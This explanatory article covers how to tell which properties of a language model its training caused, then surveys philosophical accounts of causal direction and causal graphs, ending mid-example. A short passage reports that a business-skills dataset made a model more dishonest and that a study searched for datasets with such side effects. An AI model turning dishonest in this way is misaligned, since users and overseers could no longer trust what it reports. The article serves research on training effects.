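# Telling what training caused in a model from what merely appeared alongside it

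## What it means for training to cause something in a model

Causal attribution of training means working out which properties of an AI model its training produced, and which part of the training was responsible. The property may be a behaviour, such as a verbal tic or a tendency to deceive, or a structure inside the model, such as a component that keeps track of grammar. Finding such a property in a finished model does not show where it came from. Many things change during training, so two of them can increase together without either causing the other. Some of what researchers find after training was already there before it began, and some is produced by the method they used to look for it.

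### Weights, steps and stages

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Trott's *How a model got its weights*, a good model gives "sugar" a high probability after "I like my coffee with cream and".

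Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each gradient step the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss), and computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With $\theta_k$ for the weights after $k$ steps, $G_k$ for the gradient and $\eta_k$ for the size of the step, the simplest version is

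$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k G_k .$$

The gradient at each step depends on the current weights, so removing an early batch changes every later step, even if the later batches stay the same.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training and uses a large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as example answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, which often comes late, the model generates its own answers and the training program makes high-reward answers more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. An attention head is one of many small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the token the model is currently processing.

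### Rival explanations of a feature

A feature that appears after a stage of training was sometimes caused by that stage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, from GPT-5.1 on, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit in part to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which creature metaphors had earned unusually high rewards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Those two figures could look much the same if the instruction to be nerdy merely brought out a tendency the models already had, so the evidence that training was a cause comes from the finding about rewards.

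A feature may also predate the training stage that seems to have produced it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released language model. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Pretraining must have left them in different states despite their equal scores. Some later checkpoints made large gains even with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues attribute this to dormant capability, abilities that a model has but does not fully use. If they are right, the reinforcement learning caused the higher score by drawing out arithmetic ability the model already had.

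Training can also cause by-products. A business-skills dataset used for Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and a search limited to data about honesty would have missed the cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) takes this case as one of its starting points. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets with surprising effects like this and found 6,575 of them, across eight behaviours. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict which behaviour a dataset would induce, they were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Because the search selected for surprise, the collection shows that such by-products are possible and hard to foresee, but not how often they arise in normal training.

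Finally, the feature may be an artifact of the measurement. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to re-express a model's internal activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to trained models and to copies with random weights, and in many settings the scores were similar. However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from the random copies mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. A good score alone is therefore weak evidence that training put a feature there, since the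 structure of the text or the design of the network can also produce a good score. The features also depend on the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only this seed, and in one large autoencoder only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

### Origin, present use and developmental dependence

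"Training caused this feature, and the feature causes that behaviour" runs together claims that need different evidence. Three questions are worth keeping apart:

- Origin: did training, or some part of it, produce the feature?
- Present use: does the feature drive the model's behaviour now?
- Developmental dependence: did one structure have to form before another could?

Showing that training produced a feature does not show that the finished model needs it. Some neurons in image classifiers are active only for one class of picture, and researchers once hoped to use them to understand how a network works. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later experiments found this selectivity harms performance, and that a study by Ranadive and colleagues explained it as a remnant of early training. Training produced these neurons, but the finished network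 does not need their selectivity, so they are a vestigial feature.

A component may change just as an ability appears without the model using it for that ability. Trott and a co-author measured how strongly each attention head linked an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In a small model, the attention of certain heads changed at the same point in training as the model began to tell the senses apart. A third factor could have caused both changes, even if the heads contributed nothing to the ability. So the researchers ablated the heads, meaning they disabled them to see what changed. This hurt performance more than disabling random heads did, and had no effect at early checkpoints, before the model had the ability. These heads therefore contribute to the ability, but they are not the whole mechanism, because the ability did not vanish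 when they were disabled, particularly in larger models, where the heads were highly redundant.

Ablating a structure in a finished model cannot settle whether the model's development depended on it. The structure might be necessary for a few thousand steps and useless afterwards, in which case removing it at the end would change nothing. The evidence has to come from altering the course of training. In work that Biderman and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues noticed that language models develop internal syntactic structure suddenly, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. They then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helps cause the jump.

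### The effect of a treatment

Each of these questions asks what would have been different if something else had been otherwise. The potential outcomes framework, which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, provides a notation for this, and Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply it to the stages of training. Let $T=1$ mean that a stage took place and $T=0$ that it did not, and let $Y$ be the outcome of interest, say the final model's accuracy. $Y(1)$ is the value that $Y$ would take with the stage and $Y(0)$ the value it would take without, whichever of the two happened. The effect of the stage is

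$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0).$$

We can observe only one of the two terms for a given model, because the model either went through the training stage or did not. If it did, its measured accuracy is $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ is missing. Otherwise, its measured accuracy is $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ is missing. The missing value has to be measured on another copy of the model or estimated.

The checkpoint from just before the last stage of training is often available. It is the model without that stage, so comparing it with the final model gives the effect of skipping the stage. This does not work for earlier stages. For these, Zhang and colleagues define $Y(0)$ using an imagined run in which the weights stay fixed during the stage in question and all other steps go ahead. The later steps then start from different weights, so their gradients differ too, and no saved checkpoint contains the result. Finding $Y(0)$ requires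 either carrying out that run, which is a form of counterfactual retraining, or estimating its result.

The notation also requires deciding what $T=0$ stands for. The alternative to a round of fine-tuning could be no fine-tuning or an equal amount of fine-tuning on different data, and these will generally give different effects. Either way, the definition assumes an intervention, in which someone sets $T$ from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. The formal theory of interventions defines this operation exactly.

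### One run or the whole recipe

Two runs of the same procedure with different seeds produce different models, so both potential outcomes depend on the seed. $Y_s(1)$ and $Y_s(0)$ are the outcomes with and without a piece of training when the seed is $s$. The run effect, $Y_s(1)-Y_s(0)$, is what that piece of training did in one run. The recipe effect, $\mathbb{E}_s[Y_s(1)-Y_s(0)]$, is the average run effect over many runs of the procedure.

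Biderman and colleagues illustrate the difference with data attribution, the task of finding the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples that come late in training have more influence on the finished model. Some methods in effect estimate an example's influence if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, which averages out the effect of the example's position. Others measure how much each example influenced this specific model in its actual training run. An example that happened to come near the end can therefore rank high on the second measure and low on the first, and both rankings can be correct. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two measures.

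*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) isolates the run effect by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data varies. Averaging the run effect over many seeds gives the recipe effect. The effect in a single run can't be recovered from this mean, and the two can differ greatly. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, sixteen runs with random rewards started from the same checkpoint, at 13.5% accuracy. The mean gain was 4.5 points, while the best run gained 66.5 points and ended at 80%.

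An average can even describe a result that few runs came near. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned image models from identical pretrained weights and varied only the random order of the data. In two of the set-ups, most seeds did well on unfamiliar kinds of image, while one or two out of five did much worse. Other properties vary far less across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that language-model training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

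A single pair of models is therefore weak evidence for claims about a training recipe. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, with different initial weights and data orders. If a researcher can make a change to any of these models, Sellam and colleagues suggest comparing each altered model with its own unaltered version and averaging over the pairs.

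### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 40% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. Its developers fine-tune it on medical questions and answers, and it scores 70%. They credit the medical content with the 30-point gain. A colleague then fine-tunes the original model on the same number of gardening questions and answers, with the same settings, and it scores 65% on the medical exam.

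$$\underbrace{70-40}_{30} \;=\; \underbrace{(70-65)}_{5} \;+\; \underbrace{(65-40)}_{25}$$

All three differences are effects in the sense of $Y(1)-Y(0)$, but they compare different treatments and alternatives. Fine-tuning on medicine has an effect of 30 points compared with no fine-tuning and 5 points compared with fine-tuning on gardening, so the medical content accounts for only 5 of the 30 points.

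The other 25 could have several causes. The original model may have known many of the answers but given them in a form the grader could not read. Any set of questions and answers would then have taught it the right form. Evidence suggests that fine-tuning teaches form early. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) compared the gradients from a true-or-false task with those from a randomised version that kept only the format. At the first step, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction. After 400 steps, when nearly every output was "True" or "False", their similarity had dropped to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

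Another possible explanation is that the gardening data made dormant medical knowledge from pretraining easier to use, much as random rewards seem to do for arithmetic. Or the extra training may have acted as regularisation, making the model less prone to fit accidents of its training data. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) suggests this as a reason why random words in fine-tuning data can help. In that study, scrambled words from real explanations helped more than wholly random ones, so the gardening control may also have been more relevant to medicine than it looked. If some of the gardening questions concerned poisonous plants, part of the 25 points would be due to medical content.

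Further experiments can narrow the list of possible explanations. *How2Everything* (2026) tested whether its gains in writing instructions came only from learning the format, by keeping the fine-tuning procedure fixed and varying the pretraining checkpoint. A model from early in pretraining should learn a format about as easily as a later one, so gains that depend on the checkpoint are evidence against this explanation.

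Experiments have found some effects that depend on the content of the training and others that mostly do not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, cites a model in the Qwen family that gained 29.1 points on a mathematics test with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones; Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), the improvement came entirely from the content. Fine-tuning on texts about animal welfare lowered a model's perplexity on such texts (a measure of prediction error) from 11.9 to 8.4, while fine-tuning on a control text left it at 12.4. Researchers can also make the control resemble the treatment more closely than gardening resembles medicine, as *Form, Not Content?* (2026) does by reshuffling which content goes with which task.

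The 5 points come from one model per condition. If scores vary by four or five points from seed to seed, the medical content may have contributed nothing on average, or much more than 5 points.

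## Philosophical accounts of the difference between cause and effect

We can write an effect as $Y(1)-Y(0)$ only if we already know which variable is the treatment and which is the outcome. We can't learn this from a correlation alone, because correlation is symmetric: if storms go with falling barometers, then falling barometers go with storms. Fundamental physics does not obviously provide the answer either, since its laws seem to permit the reverse of every process they permit. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, quote Stephen Hawking's remark that if state A evolves into state B under such laws, one could equally well call B the cause of A.

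Without the distinction, though, we could not separate correlations we can use to change something from those that only help us predict it. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, uses smoking and smoker's breath to explain how causal claims add this information to correlations. Both are correlated with cancer, but giving up smoking lowers the risk and treating bad breath does not. An account of causal direction should explain why setting one of two dependent variables from outside would change the other, while setting the other would not change the first.

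### Hume's rule that the cause comes first

The simplest account distinguishes cause from effect by which comes first. David Hume, in the *Treatise*, defined a cause as an object that precedes another and is contiguous to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relations to objects like the second. Contiguity and regularity are symmetric, so on this view only precedence distinguishes the cause from the effect.

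Precedence and regularity are not enough to make one event the cause of another. A barometer's needle regularly falls before a storm, but the fall does not cause the storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure is a common cause of both. Adding contiguity as a requirement hardly helps, because the barometer may hang exactly where the storm breaks, and its needle may keep falling until then.

A weaker claim is that a cause must at least come before its effect. But this would make simultaneous causation impossible by definition, along with backward causation, in which the effect comes before the cause. Some theories in physics, such as Wheeler and Feynman's theory of radiation, seem to describe backward causation. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, points out that such theories may be false of our world without being obviously incoherent.

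Price and Weslake add a second objection. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery drawn yesterday, but the result hasn't been announced. It seems absurd to do something now to make your number have come up. Hume's rule explains this only by a fact about how we use words, that we do not call earlier events effects. But if some present act did guarantee yesterday's win, you would have every reason to perform it, whatever you called the relation. So an account of causal direction has to explain why we act for the sake of later events and not earlier ones, as well as why causes usually come first.

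### Common causes and possible worlds

The barometer suggests looking for direction in the pattern of probabilities. Price and Weslake credit the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1956, with the first account that grounds causal direction in a physical asymmetry, which he expressed in probabilities. Its central structure is the common-cause fork. Let $C$ be low pressure, $A$ a falling barometer and $B$ a storm. The three form a fork if $C$ makes both $A$ and $B$ more likely, and if $A$ and $B$ are independent once we know whether $C$ occurred:

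$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C),\qquad P(A\wedge B\mid \neg C)=P(A\mid \neg C)\,P(B\mid \neg C).$$

It follows that $A$ and $B$ are correlated overall, because

$$P(A\wedge B)-P(A)P(B)=P(C)P(\neg C)\,\big[P(A\mid C)-P(A\mid\neg C)\big]\big[P(B\mid C)-P(B\mid\neg C)\big]>0.$$

Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. The probability of a storm is then 16% overall but 43% on days when the barometer falls. On low-pressure days, it is 60% whether or not the barometer falls.

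Reichenbach thought that causation runs in the direction in which forks open. A fork consists of two correlated events, neither of which causes the other, and a third event that accounts for their correlation. The third event comes before the other two, so forks open towards the future. We do not find correlations that only a later common effect accounts for.

However, we cannot identify a fork from the equations alone. If barometers lowered the pressure and the pressure then produced storms, $A$ and $B$ would still be independent given $C$, so we need other variables or the time order to tell the two cases apart. Price and Weslake raise a further problem for any account based on large-scale statistics, which is that such patterns may give no direction to a single microscopic interaction. We could stipulate that small processes have the same direction as large ones, but that would be another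 stipulation like Hume's. Woodward finds it implausible that causal direction exists only at large scales, and asks whether anyone doubts that the collision causes the scattering when proton beams collide and scatter.

David Lewis held that, for individual events, an effect typically would not have occurred if its cause had not. But people also reason backwards, as in "if there had been no storm, the pressure must not have dropped." Lewis needed a reading of these conditionals on which effects depend on causes but causes do not depend on effects. He compared possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. "If $A$ had happened, $B$ would have happened" is true when $B$ happens in the worlds most similar to ours where $A$ happens. Lewis chose not to stipulate that the most similar worlds share our past, because that would have ruled out backward causation by fiat, as Hume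 had.

Lewis looked for the asymmetry between cause and effect in the world itself. In his best-known example, President Nixon presses the nuclear button. One deterministic world is exactly like ours until just before the press, when a tiny violation of the laws (a "miracle") in Nixon's brain makes him press it, and war follows according to the laws. In the reverse case, a world has a different past from ours but the same future, because a miracle straight after the press restores the course of events we know. Lewis thought this would take a very large miracle, because the press would already have left many traces, such as heat, sound and memories, and the miracle would have to remove them all. An event has many separate sets of later facts that are each enough, given the laws, to determine that it happened, but few such sets of earlier facts.

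Adam Elga's objection to Lewis comes from the physics of entropy (roughly, disorder). Price and Weslake report it, as does Popa (2015) in *Causation as Manipulability and Temporal Direction*. In almost all the arrangements of particles compatible with the world's present large-scale state, entropy rises towards the future and, because the laws are symmetric in time, towards the past as well. Our actual arrangement is a rare exception with a low-entropy past. If we changed it very slightly and ran the laws backwards, we would almost certainly get a history quite unlike ours. That history would join our future through a tiny miracle, which Lewis thought could not happen. His asymmetry survives only if one excludes these histories, and the usual reason for excluding them is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

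### The low-entropy past

David Albert, Barry Loewer and others make that starting condition the source of causal direction. Ismael sets out the three assumptions in Albert's version:

- the laws of motion, which are symmetric in time;
- a probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with a given large-scale state, also symmetric;
- the past hypothesis, that the universe was once in a state of very low entropy.

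Only the past hypothesis distinguishes past from future. Loewer compares the resulting possibilities to a tree with one trunk in the past and many branches in the future. A small local change now can lead to large differences later, while the low-entropy start confines the large-scale past to the trunk.

Mathias Frisch replied that the structure is often more like a web. Suppose gas starts in either the left or the right chamber of a container and then spreads evenly through both. The two possible starts may lead to present states that differ only slightly in the positions of molecules, so a tiny change today would seem able to "cause" the gas to have started on the other side. Such cases are common because gases naturally spread out.

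Ismael's version relies on records. Given a low-entropy past, a footprint in sand must be the remains of a sharper footprint, and so of a footstep. The present large-scale state and the past hypothesis together fix every past event that has left a large-scale record, so changing something now cannot change the probability of those events. Nothing comparable fixes the future, so the probabilities of future events can change. This weakens Frisch's objection where another trace, such as a lab notebook, records which chamber held the gas, but the argument does not cover cases where no trace survives.

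The asymmetry appears only in large-scale descriptions of the world, which raises the worry that it merely reflects how coarse human senses are. Ismael accepts that the asymmetry depends on large-scale description but denies that this is an accident. She argues that organisms that gather and use information evolved to exploit the change in entropy, just as people build turbines to exploit a current. On her account, these organisms perceive the large-scale patterns because those patterns carry usable information.

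Price and Weslake doubt that any boundary condition could explain why acting for past ends seems absurd. They argue that if one could, then by symmetry a law that fixed the final state of the universe should make acting for future ends seem absurd, but it would not. Suppose you know that you will meet Death at noon in either Aleppo or Damascus, and that he is already on his way to the city where you will meet. You can still choose whether to board the plane to Damascus. If anything, your choice gives you a new influence over where Death has been heading. The symmetry may not hold, though, at least against Ismael, because the low-entropy past has left records all around us, but a constraint on the universe billions of years from now need not have left any yet.

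### Agency and intervention

Another family of theories explains causation in terms of action. According to Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993), an event $A$ causes a distinct event $B$ if bringing about $A$ would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about $B$. They assess the probability of $B$ supposing that someone freely brings about $A$. In the example above, observing a falling barometer raises the probability of a storm from 16% to 43%. If someone freely turns the needle down, the probability stays at 16%, so the needle's fall is not a cause of the storm.

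Menzies and Price meant this to be a reductive analysis, one that explains causation in non-causal terms. They held that people know from early childhood what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and that this experience requires no prior concept of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* raises two problems. The first is that friction between continental plates causes earthquakes, though nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price answer that such cases resemble ones people can control, such as a seismologist's simulation. The second problem is that the relevant resemblance seems to be resemblance in causes, which would make the analysis circular, since a small model can look like an earthquake and still leave out what matters at full scale.

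The other problem is that a correlation can survive a free act even when one variable does not cause the other. An experimenter might look up the atmospheric pressure and freely decide to set the barometer to match, and the needle would still predict storms. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because they expect to.

James Woodward's interventionism replaces the free act with a precise kind of change, which need not involve a human being. In his formulation, $X$ causes $Y$ if and only if it is possible to intervene on $X$ and $Y$ would change under some such intervention. The intervention need not take place; what matters is what would happen if it did. For an event or process $I$ to count as an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$, it must meet four conditions:

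1. $I$ alone fixes the value of $X$, so that the usual causes of $X$ no longer influence it.
2. $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
3. No cause of $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves all other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from any on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

The doctor violates the second condition, because giving the drug produces an expectation that aids recovery. The experimenter who checks the pressure violates the third condition. A random device that sets the needle would satisfy all four conditions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(A)$ for setting a variable in this way rather than observing it. In the invented example, $P(B\mid A)=0.43$ but $P(B\mid do(A))=P(B)=0.16$.

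On an interventionist account, if $X$ causes $Y$ and not the reverse, some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, but no intervention on $Y$ would change $X$. This test of causal direction does not refer to time, so it allows backward and simultaneous causation.

### Whether interventionism presupposes direction

Each of the four conditions uses the word "cause" or a synonym. An intervention $I$ has to cause the change in $X$, which already assumes a direction from $I$ to $X$. The philosopher John Mackie made a similar point in 1965 about theories based on control. If we can control $A$ without using $B$, and $B$ still goes along with $A$, we conclude that $B$ does not cause $A$. But this conclusion relies on knowing that our action caused $A$, rather than the other way round. We can use one known direction to find others, but this leaves unexplained how we know the first one and what makes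 it a direction.

Woodward concedes that his account is not reductive but denies that this makes it empty. To test whether $X$ causes $Y$, one needs to know how the intervention $I$ relates to $X$ and to the other causes of $Y$, but not whether $X$ causes $Y$. If one had to know that already, experiments could hardly teach us anything. The account also differs from other theories in what it counts as a cause. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, interventionism counts the failure as a cause, since an intervention that made the gardener water it would have saved the plant. Theories that require causes to pass energy or momentum to their effects do not count the failure as a cause. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main accounts of causation provides a complete reduction.

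This is a good defence of interventionism as a method and as an account of what causal claims mean, but it does not answer Mackie's question about direction itself. Popa argues that Woodward explains the asymmetry of interventions by the asymmetry of causes. On this account, we can change effects through their causes because causation already runs in that direction. She therefore proposes bringing time back into the account of causal direction. Her stronger claim is that temporal direction is among the more basic constituents of causal relations, which make manipulation possible. Her weaker claim is that people understand the difference between causes and effects through their grasp of earlier and later.

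The psychological evidence favours the weaker claim. In *A Psychological Approach to Causal Understanding and the Temporal Asymmetry* (2020), Popa draws on research into how children and adults perceive causes, assume that causes precede their effects, and use timing to infer what caused what. She grants that this early understanding is not enough to infer causal structure correctly. The evidence also gives little support to the stronger claim, because how people acquire a concept need not reveal what it refers to.

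Woodward gives two replies to the view that causal direction is based on order in time. First, people often judge direction without knowing the order of events, and some variables have no clear order. An economist may have only quarterly totals, and a psychologist's measure of a personality trait may have no date. Second, even if causes came earlier by definition, one could still ask why anyone should want a concept with that restriction. This second reply is similar to the lottery objection to Hume.

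### The challenge from deliberation

Price and Weslake also turn the lottery objection on interventionism. Even if we agree on which relations satisfy Woodward's conditions, they ask why those relations should be the ones that matter when we decide what to do. They illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly infallible predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. Causal reasoning favours taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, but people who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million. Lewis, who would have taken both, admitted that neither side had an argument that would move the other. Price and Weslake argue that a definition of causation has not explained why causation matters to choice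 if it can't explain why we should ignore good news that we don't cause.

They propose starting with deliberation, described without causal terms as reasoning about what one's possible acts would be evidence for. This reasoning already has a direction in time. If you found a silver medallion on a beach with the tiny inscription "CG 1753", the inscription might show that a certain Captain Greybeard died there. If you engraved the same inscription yourself, it would tell you nothing about the captain. When you think of something as the product of your own decision, it no longer serves as evidence about the past, because your decision is now part of its history, but it can still be evidence about the future. On their view, the asymmetry of cause and effect derives from the position of agents who deliberate first and act afterwards, much as left and right derive from the position of an observer.

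An intervention on $X$ also cuts its links to earlier causes. Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation or intervention is the more basic idea. Price and Weslake explain interventions in terms of deliberation, while Woodward treats a deliberate act as one intervention among many. Starting with deliberation immediately explains why the distinction between cause and effect matters to us. But Price and Weslake acknowledge that they have not shown how people got from deliberation to the general idea of cause, which also covers earthquakes and stars. Many philosophers also feel that their account makes causal direction depend too much on us.

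### The flagpole and its shadow

If causal direction is more than a matter of perspective, it should leave some mark on the world that people can find without acting. Woodward looks for such marks in an example made famous by the philosopher Carl Hempel. A flagpole of height $H$ stands on level ground, the sun is at an angle $A$ above the horizon, and the shadow has length $S$:

$$S=\frac{H}{\tan A}.$$

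A 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10 metres when the sun is at 45° and about 17.3 metres at 30°. We can also calculate the pole's height $H$ from the shadow's length $S$ and the sun's angle $A$, as $H=S\tan A$. Yet the height helps to explain the shadow, and not the other way round. Hempel attributed this asymmetry to human interests, because both calculations follow equally well from the laws of optics.

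Interventions give the expected causal direction, from the pole and the sun to the shadow. Shortening the pole changes the shadow, and so does replacing the sun with a lamp at another angle. Blocking the sunlight before it reaches the pole changes the shadow without changing the pole or the sun. But we know the direction without trying any of this, and in later work Woodward asks what else we could be relying on.

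One candidate is the independence of causes. If several variables do not cause one another and have no common cause, they should be statistically independent. Across many flagpoles measured at various times of day, height will be unrelated to the sun's angle, while the length of the shadow will depend on both, as expected if height and angle cause the shadow. If the shadow and the angle instead caused the height, the two supposed causes would be correlated, since shadows are longer when the sun is low, and explaining that correlation would require a further causal link. If these are the only two possibilities and no common cause is missing, the independence of height and angle shows the direction of causation.

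A second mark is the invariance of mechanisms. A relation between a cause and its effect should continue to hold, at least over some range, when something changes the cause. The formula for $S$ stays correct for taller poles and other angles of the sun. But $H=S\tan A$, read as a rule for how shadows determine heights, fails as soon as someone blocks the light. Newton's law of gravitation likewise stays the same while the masses and distances vary from case to case. In observational data, the frequencies with which a cause takes its values should correspondingly be uninformative about how it produces its effect. Machine learning researchers have used both ideas to build algorithms that infer causal direction.

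Woodward claims that facts about independence and invariance support causal reasoning and even make experiments possible. If a hidden common cause fixed both every experimenter's choices and the results, no one could carry out a genuine intervention. He does not claim that causal direction consists in these facts. Stating them requires the notion of a cause, and he regards them as facts about our world that could have been otherwise. They can also be uninformative. For example, two causes that once interacted may look independent today because other influences have obscured the connection. Papineau (2025) goes further than Woodward and develops a metaphysical theory of causation to explain why we can infer causes from probabilities at all.

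The flagpole example counts against Hempel, and to some extent against Price and Weslake, because a method that recovers the direction of causation from measurements of poles and shadows uses no information about anyone's interests or decisions. Price and Weslake could still reply that a statistical pattern, however objective, does not by itself settle what an agent should aim at. Woodward would answer that the pattern matters because it indicates what interventions would do, which leads back to the question of why interventions matter to choice.

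### What temporal order can supply

Interventionist definitions of causation do not refer to time, but time may still help in finding causes. In *Causal concepts and temporal ordering*, Stern (2021) argues that if causes always precede their effects, one can infer causal relevance, in each of the senses Woodward distinguishes, from temporal order and probabilities alone, without considering the outcome of any intervention.

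The procedure repairs Hume's rule. Suppose $X$ comes before $Y$. To test whether $X$ makes an overall difference to $Y$, we hold fixed everything relevant that happened before $X$ and check whether the two are still correlated. To test whether $X$ affects $Y$ directly, we hold fixed everything else that came before $Y$, including any intermediate steps. In the invented weather example, the pressure drops before the barometer falls. Once we hold the pressure fixed, the barometer reading gives no further information about the storm, so we can rule it out as a cause even though it comes first.

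This relies heavily on temporal order. A correlation between $X$ and $Y$ may arise because $X$ causes $Y$, because $Y$ causes $X$, or because they have a common cause. If causes always come first and we know that $X$ did, we can rule out the second explanation and use probabilities to address the third. But the argument assumes that causes come first without explaining why. It also does not apply to variables without a definite order in time, and it has difficulty if the past strictly determines $X$, because $X$ then cannot vary when the whole past is held fixed.

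In practice, the hardest condition to meet is that the variables include every relevant common cause. An observer with no record of the pressure would still mistake the barometer for a cause of the storm. Setting the needle by coin toss would correct the error, even if the observer had never heard of atmospheric pressure.

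## What interventions can reveal about causal structure

Setting a barometer's needle by coin toss shows that the needle does not cause storms, but not what does. More variables allow more possible arrangements of causes, and each experiment rules out some of them. Researchers draw these arrangements as graphs to work out which experiments would distinguish between them.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

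A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. The variables with arrows into $X$ are the parents of $X$. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob on a gas grill affects the gas level, which affects the flame, which affects how well the meat cooks. A graph without the gas level would have an arrow straight from the knob to the flame. Most of the theory excludes feedback by assuming that the graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

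If the graph omits no common cause of its variables, their joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, given its parents:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

This is the causal Markov condition. For the barometer, it gives $P(a,b,c)=P(c)\,P(a\mid c)\,P(b\mid c)$, where $c$ is the pressure, $a$ is the needle reading and $b$ is the storm.

The operator $do(X=x)$ deletes the factor for $X$, fixes $X$ at $x$ and leaves every other factor alone. In the graph, this removes the arrows into $X$. If someone sets the needle, the factor $P(a\mid c)$ disappears, and

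$$P(b\mid do(a))=\sum_c P(c)\,P(b\mid c)=0.2\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.05=0.16.$$

Observing the needle leaves the factor in place, which is why a falling needle gave 43% instead. In the grill example, overriding the flame by lighting kerosene changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because the arrow runs from gas to flame.

### Different graphs with the same independences

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, meaning the same facts about which variables are independent once we know the values of which others. The graphs $X\to Y\to Z$, $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow Z$ and $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$ are equivalent because in each, $X$ and $Z$ are dependent but become independent once we know $Y$.

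In the graph $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$, by contrast, $X$ and $Z$ are independent at first and become dependent once we know $Y$. Suppose a car will not start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. The two faults may be unrelated across all cars, but when a car will not start, learning that its battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely. This arrangement, in which two variables with no arrow between them both cause a third, is called a v-structure.

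Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how to decide whether two graphs are equivalent from the graphs alone. According to their theorem, as stated in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring arrow direction, and have the same v-structures. Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, six of which link every pair. None of the six has a v-structure, so conditional independences cannot tell them apart.

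Assumptions about the form of the causal relations can help identify the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if every relation is linear and the noise does not follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the joint distribution determines the whole graph. Most non-linear relations with additive noise also reveal their direction. These results assume that there are no hidden common causes. If the relations are linear and the noise is normal, or if the variables are discrete and nothing restricts how they depend on each other, the data identify only a class of equivalent graphs.

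### A worked example with two variables

Let $X$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y=0.8X+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)=0.36,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal, has mean 0 and is independent of $X$. Then $Y$ has variance $0.64+0.36=1$, and the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.8. Call this the forward model.

In the reverse model, $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $X=0.8Y+\varepsilon'$, again with noise of variance 0.36. In the common-cause model, neither variable affects the other. A hidden normal variable $L$, with mean 0 and variance 1, produces both:

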